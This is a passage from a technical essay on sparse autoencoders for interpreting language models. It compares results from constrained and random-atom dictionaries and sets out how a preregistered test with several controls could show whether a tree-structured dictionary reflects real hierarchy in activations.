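Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs in which each atom could use only a few coordinates of the activation. A random mask determined which ones before training began, and it never changed. The purpose was to save storage, and nobody would expect the mask to reflect how the network works. The table shows results with 64 active latents, where relative error is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation:

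| Network | Coordinates per atom | Relative error | Downstream-loss score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 7 of 512 | 0.541 | 0.817 |
| | 200 of 512 | 0.415 | 0.902 |
| | All | 0.342 | 0.947 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7 of 2,048 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| | 102 of 2,048 | 0.681 | 0.919 |
| | All | 0.489 | 0.983 |

The constraint raised the relative error from 0.342 to 0.415, even with 200 of 512 coordinates available. This is encouraging for the inference, because it suggests that a tight constraint with no basis in the data makes reconstruction measurably worse.

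The loss looks smaller when measured by the downstream score. On Qwen2.5-3B, atoms with seven coordinates kept 84% of the unrestricted SAE's score, but the distance from a perfect score grew tenfold, from 0.017 to 0.172. A hierarchical dictionary could therefore "nearly match" a flat one on this score and still make the network perform considerably worse.

Mendoza-Smith also made an informative comparison between masks of the same size. On Pythia-70M, with 200 coordinates per atom, the results were:

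| Mask | Relative error | Increase over no mask |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from a trained dictionary | 0.363 | 0.021 |
| Random | 0.415 | 0.073 |
| Atoms share a few fixed blocks of coordinates | 0.518 | 0.176 |

For the first mask, the researcher trained an unrestricted SAE, kept the 200 largest coordinates of each atom and trained again. This recovered more than two thirds of the performance lost with the random mask, although it took twice as much training. A test of a learned tree against random trees would have the same design. The last row shows that two masks that ignore the data can perform very differently even when they leave each atom the same number of coordinates. Researchers therefore need several equally restrictive controls, because the learned tree could look good next to an unusually bad one.

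The encoder caused part of the measured drop in performance. The masked SAEs used their atoms as encoder rows, while the unrestricted ones had separately trained encoders. When Mendoza-Smith replaced the encoder of the most restricted SAE on Qwen2.5-3B with a stronger solver and kept the same atoms, its downstream score rose from 0.828 to 0.901. The encoder could also exaggerate how much a tree worsens performance on control data, so the solver test should also be run there.

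#### Atoms that stay near random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used stronger restrictions on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the atoms were random and fixed. In another, they could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. A third version fixed the encoder's directions and let the atoms change. These are the BatchTopK results at L0 = 160, where probing measures how well a single latent can identify a concept and editing measures how well changes to the latents alter one fact without altering others:

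| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms near random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random atoms | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper emphasises how well the restricted SAEs do, and on some measures they come close to the fully trained ones. The latents with atoms near random directions were almost as easy to explain as those of the fully trained SAE (0.88 against 0.90). But variance explained separated the fully trained SAEs from the restricted ones better than the other measures. Across two networks and three layers, the difference in variance explained was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons, against 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Variance explained also fell steadily as the restriction tightened, to 0.734 at a minimum cosine of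 0.9 and 0.691 at 0.95.

The 78.5% in the second row of the table is less surprising than it looks, because that SAE can still learn a good deal about the activations. By the paper's calculation, an atom near a random direction has practically no chance of pointing along a given true feature. That is correct for close alignment, but an atom can stay within the limit and still lean a long way towards a feature. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, the atom $0.8r+0.6f$ is allowed, and it has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The 78.5% is therefore not what an SAE with random atoms would get.

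Both studies restrict what each atom can be, while a gate restricts which atoms can be active together, so we can't use their numbers to estimate how much a random tree would worsen reconstruction. They do show that an arbitrary constraint can measurably worsen reconstruction if it is tight enough. A match is therefore uninformative for loose gates but may be informative for tighter ones.

### A tree that would count as evidence

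The best reply on behalf of the inference is to describe a result that would be hard to get without a hierarchy. Researchers would fix a tight tree in advance, find that it costs almost nothing on real activations, and find that it costs a lot on every control. With invented numbers for the share of variance left unexplained, the result might look like this:

| Data and constraint | Flat | Constrained | Cost |
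|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations, chosen tree | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.001 |
| Real activations, random parents | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.031 |
| Real activations, blocks of equal tightness | 0.250 | 0.270 | 0.020 |
| Links cut, chosen tree | 0.260 | 0.295 | 0.035 |
| Randomly initialised network, tree chosen the same way | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.022 |

A loose gate couldn't produce this pattern, because it would worsen the results only slightly in every row. A better encoder or easier training couldn't produce it alone either, unless the benefit happened to appear only with the chosen tree on real activations. If the data had groups of latents without levels, the blocks should have done about as well as the tree.

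Suppose a tight tree would pass this test 40% of the time if the activations were hierarchical and 2% of the time if they weren't. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 and would raise the probability of a hierarchy from 50% to 95%.

That number depends on fixing the tree in advance. If researchers try 20 trees and report the best, and each has an independent 2% chance of passing on data without a hierarchy, the chance that at least one passes is 33%. On hierarchical data, at least one would almost certainly pass. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 20 to about 3, and the same published result supports a 75% probability that the data is hierarchical. The tree could come from WordNet, or from activations that the researchers don't use in the test. They would also need to fix in advance how active a parent may be, how many latents may sit directly under the root, and how small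 a difference counts as a match.

Zhang and colleagues followed a similar procedure with two measures of hierarchical structure. They chose the measures using one set of families, then applied them unchanged to held-out families. The correlations barely weakened, from −0.68 to −0.61 at one layer and from −0.93 to −0.91 at another. This shows that it is practical to test a claim about hierarchy on data that wasn't used to form it, although these aren't reconstruction results.

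Failing the test would be weaker evidence against a hierarchy than passing it would be for one. With the same invented probabilities, a failure lowers the probability of a hierarchy only from 50% to 38%, because even a correct tree would fail 60% of the time. One reason it might fail is that every active parent adds to its L0. Comparing the dictionaries at equal description length would reduce this disadvantage and make a correct tree more likely to pass, provided the flat dictionary and the controls get equally efficient codes.
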